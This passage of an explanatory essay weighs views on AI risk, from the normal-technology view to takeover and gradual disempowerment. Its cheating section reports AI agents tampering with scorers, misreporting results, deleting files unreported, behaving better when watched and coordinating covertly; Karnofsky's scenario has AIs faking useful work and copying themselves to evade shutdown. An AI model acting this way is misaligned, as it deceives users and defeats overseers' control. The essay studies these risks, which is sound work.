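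Two papers is a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written what they were grading and may have preferred their own approach. But other groups found similar weaknesses. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked recent models to find a training technique as good as one that humans had recently published, which the models had never seen. The best attempt achieved 15% of that technique's gain. Welleck (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, had nine agents write 135 follow-up papers on problems supplied by scientists at American national laboratories. None met all the scientists' conditions, and 114 failed an integrity check, most often for claiming work the agent had never done or reporting numbers that contradicted its records. Agents do better on shorter tasks. OpenAI says its agents complete 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours, according to Udinmwen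 (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, although it still describes people as central to AI development.

Mathematical results from autumn 2026 are a bigger problem for Narayanan's claim about creativity. In July he thought language models were nowhere close to the great moments of scientific invention, when someone sees a surprising connection between distant problems, though he allowed for a few counterexamples in narrow areas of mathematics. In October OpenAI posted solutions to, or progress on, 372 mathematics problems, which its model had mostly received in a single prompt, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI*. In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's model, Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. The Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain software for checking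 proofs, certified the proof as correct the next day.

Narayanan could reply that a computer can check a proof, so these results are of the kind where he expected AI to do well. But he had called creativity "the epitome of an unverifiable task", and the proofs show that creative work can have a result that is easy to verify. Finding a proof may take ideas that nobody has had before, even though checking it is mechanical. A narrower claim remains plausible, that AI is still weak at work whose results are hard to check, which includes much of deciding what to investigate. How much this would hold back self-improvement depends on how much of AI research consists of such work.

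Narayanan agrees with people who say AGI already exists, if AGI means AI that can perform a range of economically valuable tasks. He thinks AI could transform the economy even if models stopped improving, once people had spent a couple of decades removing the obstacles to using it. He therefore accepts that AI can have enormous effects on work without superintelligence, but he expects people to remain in charge of their jobs even as AI changes those jobs radically.

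Narayanan and Kapoor regard superintelligence as incoherent or impossible, depending on the definition. Narayanan believes that a surprising number of tasks have limits on how well or how fast they can be done, and that people are already close to those limits. For example, AI could suggest a cancer drug quickly, but testing a drug often takes thousands of people and 10 to 15 years. Chaos in the atmosphere also makes it practically impossible to predict the weather precisely a year ahead. In other tasks, he argues, people are limited by their learning and tools, not their biology, so better AI also makes people more capable.

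These arguments mostly concern what intelligence can achieve in the world. A system could be superintelligent in Bostrom's sense and still have to wait ten years for a clinical trial, so the disagreement about superintelligence is partly about what the word means. One achievement can also make another more likely without logically implying it, and people who worry about self-improvement usually mean something like this. Narayanan and Kapoor partly concede this point. They write in a footnote to their guide that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if someone achieves self-improvement, and the keynote defends the framework "unless and until" there is such a discontinuity. Yet Narayanan also told the audience that nothing an AI company does in a lab will put everyone out of work, which is hard to reconcile with that exception.

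### The missing quadrant

Kapoor and Narayanan started a research organisation called STABL with Rishi Bommasani in November 2026. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), by all three, sorts views about AI by whether they take seriously its power to transform society, and whether they take seriously the obstacles between better AI and its effects. The three accuse many AI chief executives of ignoring the obstacles because they assume superintelligence will remove them. They say some of the industry's strongest critics share this assumption and so concentrate on slowing AI down. They say other people treat existing professions and rules as fixed and try to make the technology fit, and they cite resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers.

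They take both the technology and the obstacles seriously. If clinical trials would delay the benefits of AI-designed drugs, they want to know what prevents more testing by computer simulation and how regulators could change their procedures. They still expect human and organisational change to set the pace. But AI would change society sooner if such reforms succeeded, so a forecast that the change will take decades depends partly on institutions being slow to reform.

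Kapoor and colleagues want a broad set of safety defences that includes alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, but is not limited to it. They call societal resilience, the ability of institutions to absorb, resist and recover from harm, the most neglected defence. Because they expect highly capable models to remain widely available, they do not want to rely only on making each model safe or keeping it from people who would misuse it.

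### Could organisations adapt faster this time?

AI may be able to do part of the work of adapting a firm to its use, which an electric motor could not do for a factory. An AI agent can follow written instructions, use a firm's existing software, write code to connect two databases and draft new procedures for staff. A firm might then get much of the benefit before it reorganised, and reorganise faster when it did.

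Narayanan and Kapoor accept that instant access to new AI tools has probably made diffusion slightly faster. But they argue that earlier technology has already sped up many of the parts of work that AI handles well, and that regulation or other outside constraints hold back the rest. They add that rivals in law and scientific research may use AI mainly to outdo each other, with little gain for society. These arguments are convincing for hospitals and courts, but weaker for firms that sell digital products under few special rules, where managers may not need anyone else's permission to change how people work.

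New firms are another difficulty for the forecast, because they have no old way of working to undo. The history of electric factories suggests this matters, since the new layout spread during a building boom. How much it matters depends on how fast new firms can take customers from old ones. In a hypothetical industry where firms built around AI take 3% of the older firms' remaining business each year, they would need about 23 years to win half the market, while at 10% a year they would need about seven. New firms still need licences, customers' trust and someone to accept liability, so the slower rate may be realistic in medicine. Narayanan and Kapoor do not answer this objection directly, but Narayanan has suggested that software firms might disappear, so he does not expect today's companies to survive unchanged.

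*is ai as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises a different objection. It points out that brain power took over when machines replaced muscle power, and asks what would take over if machines replaced brain power too. Narayanan's answer is that people will decide what to build, judge the results and keep control. He describes a race between people using AI and AI acting alone, and thinks people can win it if they make the right choices about how to use the technology. He allows that this might become impossible in the distant future.

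## The view that systems short of superintelligence are the main danger

Narayanan and Kapoor think people can stay in control of AI as it spreads through the economy. Others think AI could cause a catastrophe without being superintelligent, and that using it everywhere would make this easier. Their argument has three premises:

- The skills premise is that a catastrophe would take only abilities that AI already has or nearly has, such as finding security flaws, doing research and persuading people.
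- The numbers premise is that systems with these abilities will be numerous and at work throughout the economy.
- The safeguards premise is that they will arrive before people have much better ways of controlling them or limiting the damage.

If all three are true, people face a serious danger before superintelligence exists. This might still not be the main danger, because superintelligence might be worse or follow within months. The argument is also incomplete without a cause of the harm, which could be people misusing AI or AI systems pursuing aims their developers did not intend.

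In *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, the careers charity 80,000 Hours accepts much of this view. It argues that AI with a narrower range of abilities than a person could still threaten humanity's survival, and that AI systems could gather the resources for a takeover more easily if people had already given them crucial roles in the economy. But it expects the greatest risks to come from systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of work.

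### Karnofsky's argument from numbers

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on the blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued that AI systems could defeat humanity through their numbers, even without superintelligence. He imagined AI that could do whatever a person working remotely from a computer could do, in numbers that rivalled the human population, whereas Bostrom had described a superintelligence able to out-plan everyone and invent overwhelming weapons. Karnofsky assumed that the systems would cooperate to overthrow humanity, and left the question of why AI might attack people for later posts.

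His estimate relies on the fact that training a model takes far more computing than running one copy of it. Once training ends, the developer can use the same amount of computing to run copies:

copies running for a year = operations used in training ÷ operations one copy uses in a year

Karnofsky took his figures from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, adjusted for human-level AI arriving fairly soon, around 2036. He assumed 10³⁰ operations to train the system and 10¹⁴ operations per second to run a copy. One copy would use about 3.2 × 10²¹ operations a year, so the computation needed for training would be enough to run about 317 million copies for a year. That is more than 100 times the number of people in the American armed forces, including reserves, and about 6% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to buy or rent more hardware, and find ways to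 run more copies on each machine.

One objection to the skills premise is that these AIs would have no bodies. Karnofsky replies that they could recruit human allies, operate machines remotely and pay for what they needed. He compares them to a huge population of skilled humans on another planet who attack civilisation over the internet.

One objection to the safeguards premise is that people could switch off the servers. Karnofsky thinks the AIs would behave well until they had somewhere safe to run, perhaps on property that human allies had rented for them, or on a company's own servers, hidden by faked records of useful work. He expects some warning signs, but points out that revolutions have them too and can still move quickly from calm to fighting. Keeping human-level AI scarce might not help either, because one escaped system could rent computing power and copy itself.

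Karnofsky admits that his account of how AIs would avoid a shutdown is speculative. The hardest practical step seems to be getting from a large population of AIs to military strength, because that requires factories, materials and human helpers, all of which take time and leave traces.

The scenario also includes little about what governments would do before 2036. At 2021 prices, a training run of 10³⁰ operations would have cost around $10 trillion, or about a tenth of the world's annual output. A state would probably have to pay for much of it, and rival states would try to copy, steal or sabotage the result. The first developer might have the technology to itself for only a year or two, so its AIs would soon face other countries' AIs. This weakens the numbers premise as Karnofsky uses it, because the hundreds of millions of copies would not all be on one side. But the same rivalry supports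 the safeguards premise, because a country in second place would have little reason to spend time on safety, and a state might build the kind of fortified computing sites, with their own power supply, that a hostile AI would need.

### The calculation with 2026 figures

Training the models that exist so far has taken much less computing than Karnofsky assumed. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. The computing needed to run a model is harder to estimate. A plausible figure is 10¹³ operations per second per copy, which is roughly what a model needs to produce 50 fragments of text a second if it uses 100 billion parameters (the numbers it learns in training) for each one.

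At that rate a copy uses about 3.2 × 10²⁰ operations a year, so 10²⁶ operations would run about 300,000 copies for a year. This is a thousandth of Karnofsky's figure, and closer to the size of one very large company's staff than to that of a rival civilisation. The copies would also be less capable than the remote workers he imagined, as agents' results on the Remote Labor Index show.

The lower figure is less reassuring than it looks. Karnofsky used the training run as a stand-in for the hardware a developer would have, and he assumed a run ten times larger than Cotra's central estimate of what would be available in 2036. A training run is a poor stand-in when it uses only a small part of a company's computing power. If a better method cut the operations needed for training by 90%, the formula would give 90% fewer copies, even though the company had just as many chips.

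It makes more sense to count the chips:

copies running at once = operations per second from all available chips ÷ operations per second for one copy

Suppose a company trains a model with 10²⁶ operations over 100 days. The chips must perform about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations per second, enough to run 1.2 million copies at once. After training, the same chips can run that many copies for years. If they were only 5% of the company's chips, the whole stock could run 23 million. The 5% is invented, and chips usually run models less efficiently than they train them, but the example shows how far an estimate based on a single training run can understate the possible workforce. Karnofsky's point about copies earning money to rent hardware also depends on how many chips exist and who will rent them out, whatever it cost to train the model.

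Most of these chips are already used for research or for serving customers, so a developer could not turn them all over to a new workforce without giving up its income. But the copies working for customers may matter most for a takeover, because they already have access to companies' systems.

### Misuse by people

Misuse is the simplest route from present abilities to a catastrophe because it doesn't require AI systems to have hidden aims or cooperate with each other. 80,000 Hours points out that an AI that excelled only at biotechnology could help people develop dangerous pathogens. An AI useful only for cyberattacks could shift the balance of power between countries.

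The evidence is stronger for cyberattacks than for biological weapons. Bengio and colleagues report that criminals and state-linked groups already use AI tools in attacks. Several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons. That is a good reason for caution, but it does not show that a novice could succeed, since making a weapon also takes materials and laboratory work.

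The safeguards are imperfect. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by an AI security company, gives the chance that a single attempt to get around a model's biological safeguards will succeed. In November 2026 it was 2.9% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, someone who made 24 at the lower rate would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once. But a company can suspend the account of someone who keeps trying, and one success may give an attacker nothing useful.

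### Training that rewards high scores

The other possible cause of harm is AI systems acting on aims of their own, which Karnofsky's post took for granted. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback and a member of the OpenAI Foundation's board, warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years" in the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026 (Wells 2026, *Driverless*). He meant that AI systems would control what happens on Earth, and anyone who tried to stop them would be as powerless as one person against the American military. He put the risk for the next year alone at around one in ten, according to *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin 2026).

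Christiano worries that training rewards models for scoring well instead of for helping people, a concern Field (2026) covers in *'Sock puppets'*. As a model attempts many tasks, training strengthens whatever behaviour scores well. If an agent passes a software test by tampering with it and the grader doesn't notice, training strengthens the tampering. Researchers call this reward hacking. A model that learns it may also learn what its graders can and cannot see.

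A system acting against a company or government would not have to overpower it directly. Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, quotes Christiano as saying the system could recruit human allies or "play off humans with conflicting goals". If a government tried to shut it down, the public might not be able to tell whether the problem was the AI, the government or a technology company.

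None of this obviously requires superintelligence, but Christiano defines a takeover in terms of power and does not specify how intelligent the systems would be. Constantin also reports him saying that AI companies should immediately stop working on algorithms. This suggests he worries about rapid progress as well as systems like today's, so his warning only partly fits this view. His probabilities are personal judgements, although unusually well-informed ones.

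### How often AI agents cheat

Gray Swan has tested how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. As Faisal (2026) describes in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, the company put each model through 25 scenarios in 11 computer environments and repeated each variant five times. Cheating included tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeated its purpose, and crossing a boundary. One agent, asked to free up space in shared storage, deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting it. Gray Swan worked out the share of runs in which a model cheated and averaged it over the scenarios. These are some of the results for the 20 models in December 2026:

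| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The margins of error are wide (the plausible range for Claude Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%), so the order of models with similar scores means little. But the difference between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be chance. It counts against the safeguards premise because some developers evidently know how to reduce cheating, although customers can still choose the models that cheat most.

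An employer cannot use these figures to estimate how often an agent will cheat in everyday work. Each test scenario has to offer some way to cheat, while many real tasks offer no shortcut worth taking. Gray Swan also weights all scenarios equally, regardless of how common each situation is in real use. A different set of scenarios can produce quite different rates. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), by the LessWrong writer peralice, describes an unfinished benchmark on which Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and Opus 5.5 about 30%, although the two models got the same score on Gray Swan's test.

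Models may also behave better when they know someone is testing them. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs of one scenario designed to tempt it. When peralice added a line saying the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. These results come from a couple of days' work on a single scenario, and peralice calls them very tentative. But Bengio and colleagues also report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, which could let dangerous abilities go unnoticed before release.

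Graders can miss cheating too. At first peralice thought the benchmark's graders were falsely accusing Fable 5.2, but a closer look showed that the model had misreported the numbers in its own code. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants cheats that a program can detect automatically, because human inspectors and AI judges can both be unreliable. This makes detecting the planted cheats more reliable, but it measures the rate of cheating only on those tasks.

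*Documented AI Agent Incidents*, by the evaluator METR, lists 44 real cases in which agents took steps clearly against their users' intentions, 25 of them involving both overreach and deception. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, by Reward Hacking in the Wild, has 3,607 unverified reports from users and classes 121 as severe. Neither collection records how many tasks agents completed without trouble, so neither shows how often such incidents happen.

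*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found cheating in every one of its capability evaluations. According to CyberScoop, more capable models were no more likely to cheat, and the researchers blamed training methods. This supports the view that AI need not be superintelligent to act against people's wishes. But cheating on a test is far less serious than trying to take power. Faisal mentions Anthropic research from August 2026 in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misbehaviour. This makes a link between cheating and seeking power more plausible, but it does not show that the misbehaviour would extend to a takeover.

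### Whether AIs would check each other or act together

AI agents would not necessarily all be on one side. A bank's AI may be looking for fraud while a thief's AI is committing it, and neither has any reason to help the other. Many competing systems could therefore keep each other in check, which would undermine the numbers premise. Karnofsky replies that a balance of power among companies and governments is no help if the AIs have more in common with each other than with their owners. The balance that matters is then between AIs and people, both in their numbers and in what they control. This reply works only if the AIs cooperate, which his post assumes.

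There is some evidence that AI agents from the same developer can cooperate without permission. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI agents communicated and collaborated covertly before a cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face. According to Faisal, roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to deceive the scorer of a cybersecurity test. They were all trying to do well on the same test, so the episode does not show that rival companies' systems would cooperate with each other, or that any of them would cooperate against humanity. Hugging Face disclosed the attack within the month, while the AIs Karnofsky describes would have to stay hidden for much longer.

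Bad behaviour can also spread between agents that have no common plan. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments in which 20,111 agents, running on six leading models, could see each other's work. After seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% of agents cheated too. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

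This is a problem for anyone relying on AIs to check each other, because the checks work best when the AIs fail independently. However, Vaid's agents were copying a shortcut on a shared task and had no opposing interests. An agent assigned to catch cheats for a competitor might behave differently.

### Why a sudden workforce is hard to use

A manager who suddenly had a million capable new workers would struggle to employ them, because someone would have to divide up the work and stop them from getting in each other's way. Companies would have some time to prepare, and AI could do part of the managing, but new products would still need physical tests, factories and often a regulator's approval. These constraints are a reason to doubt one part of the numbers premise, that AI will be at work throughout the economy soon after it becomes capable.

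*The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) describes a simple model in which a project consists of many decisions. AI can handle the routine ones, but people have to specify the novel ones, divide up the work, check it and correct mistakes. If each of these tasks takes a fixed amount of human effort per decision, a project twice as large needs twice the human effort, however many agents are available.

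The limit on speed is the same as in parallel computing. If people must make a share *n* of the decisions, and *A* agents divide the rest equally, the work goes 1 ÷ (*n* + (1 − *n*)/*A*) times faster. When *n* is 10%, the work goes 9.9 times faster with a thousand agents, and still slightly less than ten times faster with 300,000. Liang acknowledges that the result could change if agents learned during a task, or if software could check their work.

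This is a good reason to doubt that employers could quickly absorb hundreds of millions of AI workers, but a weaker reason to doubt the danger. In the model, people decide what they want and then check that they got it. Liang explicitly leaves out AI that pursues its own goals, which would not have to wait for human instructions. He also concludes that the bottleneck holds AI back in frontier research but not in exploiting existing knowledge, so it would offer little protection against misuse that relied on known methods.

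Agents' unreliability could be a greater obstacle to a takeover. Liang calculates that an agent that succeeds at each step 99% of the time would complete a 100-step task only 37% of the time, and at 95% per step the chance falls below 1%. A programmer can let an agent try again after a mistake, but a hostile AI that failed visibly might alert the people it was trying to deceive. This counts against the skills premise, because an agent able to do each part of a takeover might still be unable to complete all of it unnoticed. However, employers want more reliable agents, and greater reliability would shrink this obstacle.

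## The view that replacing human labour would cost people their power

The takeover that Karnofsky and Christiano describe requires an attacker. Other researchers think people could lose control of their future without one, because companies and governments would gradually stop needing people's work. This could happen even if AI systems always did exactly what their owners asked.

### How people could lose influence without an attack

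*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that institutions serve people for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, for example by voting or choosing what to buy. Institutions also need human work and thought to function, so neglecting people harms the institutions themselves, even where nobody votes. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it.

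The process would begin with firms replacing workers with AI because it is cheaper. Firms that refused would lose customers to those that didn't. In the United States, pay for labour has stayed at around 60% of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70% of GDP. If wages shrank, people would also lose much of their influence as consumers, and firms would produce more of what the owners of AI wanted, or what AI systems with their own budgets ordered.

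Governments would then depend less on their citizens. A government that relies on income tax collects more when its citizens are healthy, educated and productive, but it would gain much less from schools if most of its revenue came from AI profits. Governments also need soldiers, police officers and officials, any of whom may refuse an order. AI surveillance and autonomous weapons would leave fewer people in a position to refuse, and would make a revolt easier to stop. People might still vote, but a government that weakened their vote would have less to fear from strikes, unpaid taxes or mutiny.

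Kulveit and colleagues doubt that one institution could easily correct another. If a government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, it would replace lost wages, but people who used to fund the state would depend on it, so the state would gain leverage over them. Companies that grew rich from AI could also spend money on lobbying and public persuasion, as the tobacco industry did for decades.

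In the milder outcome, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people may be richer than today but control a shrinking share of resources and decisions. They compare this to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and wider audiences than before but whose cultures have little influence within modern states. In the worse outcome, absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people struggle to meet basic needs. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in extinction.

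Drago and Laine (2025) argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that states and companies invest in people because people bring in taxes or profits and can threaten these institutions' hold on power. AI that replaces labour would weaken both motives. They say firms might replace labour in stages, first hiring fewer entry-level workers, then laying off junior staff when a recession or a bad quarter provides a reason, and eventually replacing managers.

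Neither account depends on superintelligence or a hostile AI. Kulveit and colleagues argue that many small improvements could be enough, and Drago and Laine expect AI to replace labour before it transforms the world in other ways. But both accounts require AI far more capable than today's agents. On the Limitless Podcast, Drago said the curse depends on AI that can automate most or all human labour. A government would also need capable robots to do without human soldiers and builders. In the last stage Drago and Laine describe, which they call their most speculative, AI runs some companies better than any executive could. AI that good at everything would be close to superintelligence.

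*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises scenarios of gradual disempowerment for assuming uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stopped once AI could do most desk jobs, states would still need millions of soldiers, builders and care workers, and would still collect tax from them. People would lose some bargaining power, but far from all of it.

### What oil states suggest

The main historical evidence comes from rentier states, whose governments get most of their income from a resource such as oil. Countries rich in natural resources tend to have slower growth and more poverty than countries with more varied economies, a pattern economists call the resource curse. Drago and Laine attribute much of it to incentives, since a ruler who can sell oil has little financial reason to build schools.

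Drago and Laine's own examples show how much the effects of resource wealth vary. From 1995 to 2014, Oman and Equatorial Guinea both earned slightly over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources, and each had been under the same autocrat since the 1970s. Deaths among young children fell from 159 per thousand live births in 1971 to 9 in 2010 in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom Drago and Laine cite, attribute such differences to whether rulers face a credible threat of revolt. Norway used its oil to build a national fund worth over $300,000 per person.

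Norway was a stable democracy with an effective civil service long before it found oil. This is encouraging for countries that already have strong institutions, although Drago and Laine consider Norway's path narrow and note that global freedom had declined for 19 straight years by 2024. They also expect AI to be a harder test than oil. Oil eventually runs out, which gives governments a reason to develop other industries. Oil revenue can pay for soldiers and officials, but AI could replace them, and it could help a government detect a revolt before it became dangerous.

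Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. In 2022, corporate taxes provided 11.5% of government revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. They would see a sign of the curse if AI came to provide a share like the 30% that Norway gets from oil or the 75% that Saudi Arabia gets. But Norwegians live very well, so such a share would show only that a country was exposed to the curse and wouldn't establish that its people were suffering from it.

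Pensioners are another partial counterexample. They do little paid work, yet in many democracies they secure large pensions by voting. But the state still needs younger people's labour, so we can't infer from pensioners' success how much power votes would give people if hardly anyone worked.

### Two arguments for treating work as a safety issue

Some people in AI safety think technological unemployment is the main danger from AI. They argue that societies look after people largely because working people produce what everyone lives on. If humans stayed competitive at most tasks, even an AI that cared nothing for them would have a reason to trade with them or, at worst, enslave them. Once it could do everything more cheaply itself, it would have no such reason to keep them alive. On this argument, being useful could protect people even if alignment failed.

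Successful alignment would not remove the problem entirely. Developers would have to decide what kind of human life their AI should preserve, and people might lose some abilities they value if nobody needed them. People might be able to live off accumulated wealth, but only if they could keep it.

In *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work*, Hazra, Majumder and Chakrabarty (2025) start from harms they attribute to present-day AI. They argue that the most urgent danger may be that AI takes away workers' "economic dignity" and control over their working lives. When AI can supply a skill cheaply, the skill becomes less scarce and people who have it lose bargaining power, while the owners of AI gain. The paper cites research that found 21% fewer postings for freelance writing and coding jobs after ChatGPT appeared.

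Besides lost jobs, their list of risks includes companies releasing systems before testing them properly, poorer countries depending on foreign AI, and developers training models on the work of writers and artists without paying them fairly. They also worry that AI could harm learning, and cite an experiment in which students who relied on GPT-4 during mathematics practice did worse when working without it.

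Hazra and colleagues answer two objections. The first is that AI safety should deal only with catastrophes. They reply that smaller harms can also build up into a catastrophe, which the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh calls accumulative risk, and that falling shared prosperity could destabilise societies in this way. The second is that markets will create new jobs, as they did after the Industrial Revolution. Hazra and colleagues think generative AI is different because it can automate complex mental work in many industries, and because firms are adopting it faster than workers can adapt.

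This argument doesn't depend on a forecast about human-level AI, so it is easier to accept than the intelligence curse. But the harms the paper documents are smaller, and it gives little evidence that they would combine into a catastrophe. The paper makes a good case that AI safety should include AI's effects on work, but a weaker case that these effects should be the top priority.

### The reply from comparative advantage

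The predictions that people would lose power assume that AI would leave them with little work worth paying for. Some economists reply that people could keep well-paid jobs even if AI became better than them at everything. *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, a 2024 essay that the economics writer Noah Smith republished with clarifications in 2026, makes this argument. The argument relies on comparative advantage, the principle that everyone gains when each producer does the work for which they give up the least. An investor who types faster than any secretary still hires one, because typing would take time away from making deals.

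Smith applies this to a medical appointment. Suppose a certain amount of computing can produce $1,000 of value by doing a doctor's work for an hour, or $2,000 by doing an electrical engineer's. A human doctor produces $200 in the same hour. The AI is five times as productive at medicine, but using it there means giving up $2,000 to gain $1,000. If the AI does the engineering and the person sees the patient, they produce $2,200 together.

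The argument depends on a limit that applies to AI but not to people. Econlib describes people as limited by time and AI as limited by computing power. Smith says only that human jobs are possible if computing stays scarce enough, not that they are guaranteed.

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) presents a mathematical model of an economy in which computing can do all valuable work. In this model, AI takes over all the work essential to growth, but people may keep some of the other work because the computing has better uses. According to Fortune (2026), Restrepo suggests those uses might include fusion energy and defence against asteroids, "leaving large parts of the labor market unchanged."

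### What an hour of human work would be worth

Comparative advantage shows that people could still do something useful, but not that it would support them. *Why I'm Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage* points out that the principle does not determine wages, the number of jobs or who gets the gains. When an AI can do the same work as a person, its price limits the person's wage:

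highest hourly wage = price of an AI hour ÷ (AI output per hour ÷ human output per hour)

Suppose an hour of AI work costs $0.10 and produces ten times as much as an hour of human work. An employer can then replace an hour of human work with six minutes of AI work, and so has no reason to pay a person more than $0.01 an hour.

A shortage of computing power raises this ceiling because employers bid against each other for chips. The price of an hour of AI work then depends on what that hour could earn elsewhere, even if it uses little electricity. In the table, the AI is always ten times as productive as a person, and only its price changes. The table compares the yearly wages of a person who works 2,000 hours with the income, before costs, of someone who owns enough hardware to run one copy of the AI all year.

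| Price of an AI hour | Highest hourly wage | Highest yearly wages | Yearly income from one AI copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.10 | $0.01 | $20 | $876 |
| $10 | $1 | $2,000 | $87,600 |
| $200 | $20 | $40,000 | $1,752,000 |

At $200 an hour, the worker could earn a living. But scarcity raises the owner's income in the same proportion, so the owner receives about 44 times as much in every row. Smith also worries about this and doubts that doctors and hairdressers would be content with a small raise while a few owners of AI became unimaginably rich.

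Much therefore depends on how scarce computing would be. Smith argues that computing could never become abundant enough to make comparative advantage irrelevant, because a richer society would find more valuable uses for it. But this doesn't determine what people would earn. If companies could keep adding chips at low cost, competition would push the price of an hour of AI work down towards the cost of supplying it, even as the total value of AI grew. Smith's stronger evidence for scarcity is that chip factories are hard to build and that the cost of one has tended to double every four years.

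People might not starve on a wage of one cent, because prices would fall too. If AI did all the work behind the things people buy, a cent would pay for as much work as a person does in an hour. But food, housing and fuel also require land and energy, and AI companies would compete for both. Smith compares this to horses. Pulling things was still the work horses did best after motor vehicles arrived, but their owners got rid of most of them because the land and care they needed had more profitable uses.

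Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, guessed that there was about a one in three chance of wages falling below subsistence before 2045, and a two in three chance before 2125. Smith expects governments to prevent mass starvation by taxing the owners of AI or limiting its use of resources. This is plausible, but it requires governments to keep answering to people whose labour they no longer need, which Kulveit, Drago and their co-authors doubt.

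Restrepo's model, as presented in slides, gives a more hopeful result for pay, with average wages never falling below their level before AI. If they did, a representative group of workers could move somewhere without AI and produce more by themselves. But the group would need land and energy, and production in the slides uses only labour and computing. The result also applies only to the average, so some workers could still lose a great deal.

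The same model shows how people could keep their wages and still lose economic influence. In the long run, each worker earns the value of the computing it would take to replace them, and labour's share of national income is:

labour's share = *H* ÷ (*Q* + *H*)

Here *H* is the computing needed to replace all human work and *Q* is the computing available. Workers receive half of all income when *Q* equals *H*, but only 1% when *Q* is 99 times *H*, even though their wages have not changed. This is very close to what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, so their concern about power remains even if wages hold up.

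Owning land or capital changes the result for an individual. A farmer who owns land but can earn only one cent an hour can hire AI and robots to work it, and may end up richer than before, while a tenant with the same wage cannot pay the rent. If ownership were widespread, most people could live without jobs, but much of the world's population owns very little.

### Lost wages and lost property

Critics of the unemployment argument think it confuses losing work with losing property. Many retired people live well without a job, so losing work is not a catastrophe in itself. As long as AI systems respected property rights, humanity as a whole could live off its land and resources even if human labour were worth nothing. The critics worry that powerful AI would take the land, because that would be easier than buying it from owners who might not want to sell. Keeping people in work would not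 prevent this, just as full employment does not protect a country from invasion.

Defenders of the argument reply that property is secure only because courts, police and armies enforce it. Those institutions answer to people partly because they have to recruit people. If AI enforced property rights, an owner's security would depend on whether the AI obeyed the law and on who could change the law. Past wealth might not be enough for owners to keep their influence over the law. Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy, which began the Industrial Revolution in a strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs.

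People could also lose their property without anyone breaking the law. A legislature under pressure from AI companies could change the tax rules or allow AI systems to own land. Owners might hand control of their assets to AI one at a time, because each decision brought a better return.

The critics are right that the two problems need different solutions. Paying everyone an income would not stop a hostile AI from seizing land, and a government could still cut that income even if AI were obedient. But if developers could make AI reliably respect property law, they could probably also make it respect laws that support people without property. Whether such laws existed would then depend on how much political influence people still had.

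Losing jobs would weaken that influence, but it would not by itself cause anyone to seize property. How much the two dangers interact depends partly on timing. If AI became able to take property by force while most people still had jobs, their economic value would give them little protection. If people had lost their jobs decades earlier, they would face that threat with much less influence over the institutions meant to protect them.

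## The view that superintelligence would come first or soon after

Many forecasters doubt that superintelligence would come decades after mass unemployment. Some expect a gap of a few years, and others expect superintelligence while most people still have jobs. They argue that AI would need a wider range of abilities to put people out of work for good than to do scientific research, and that AI companies will automate their own research before most other work, which would speed up all later progress.

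### What it would take to make people unemployable

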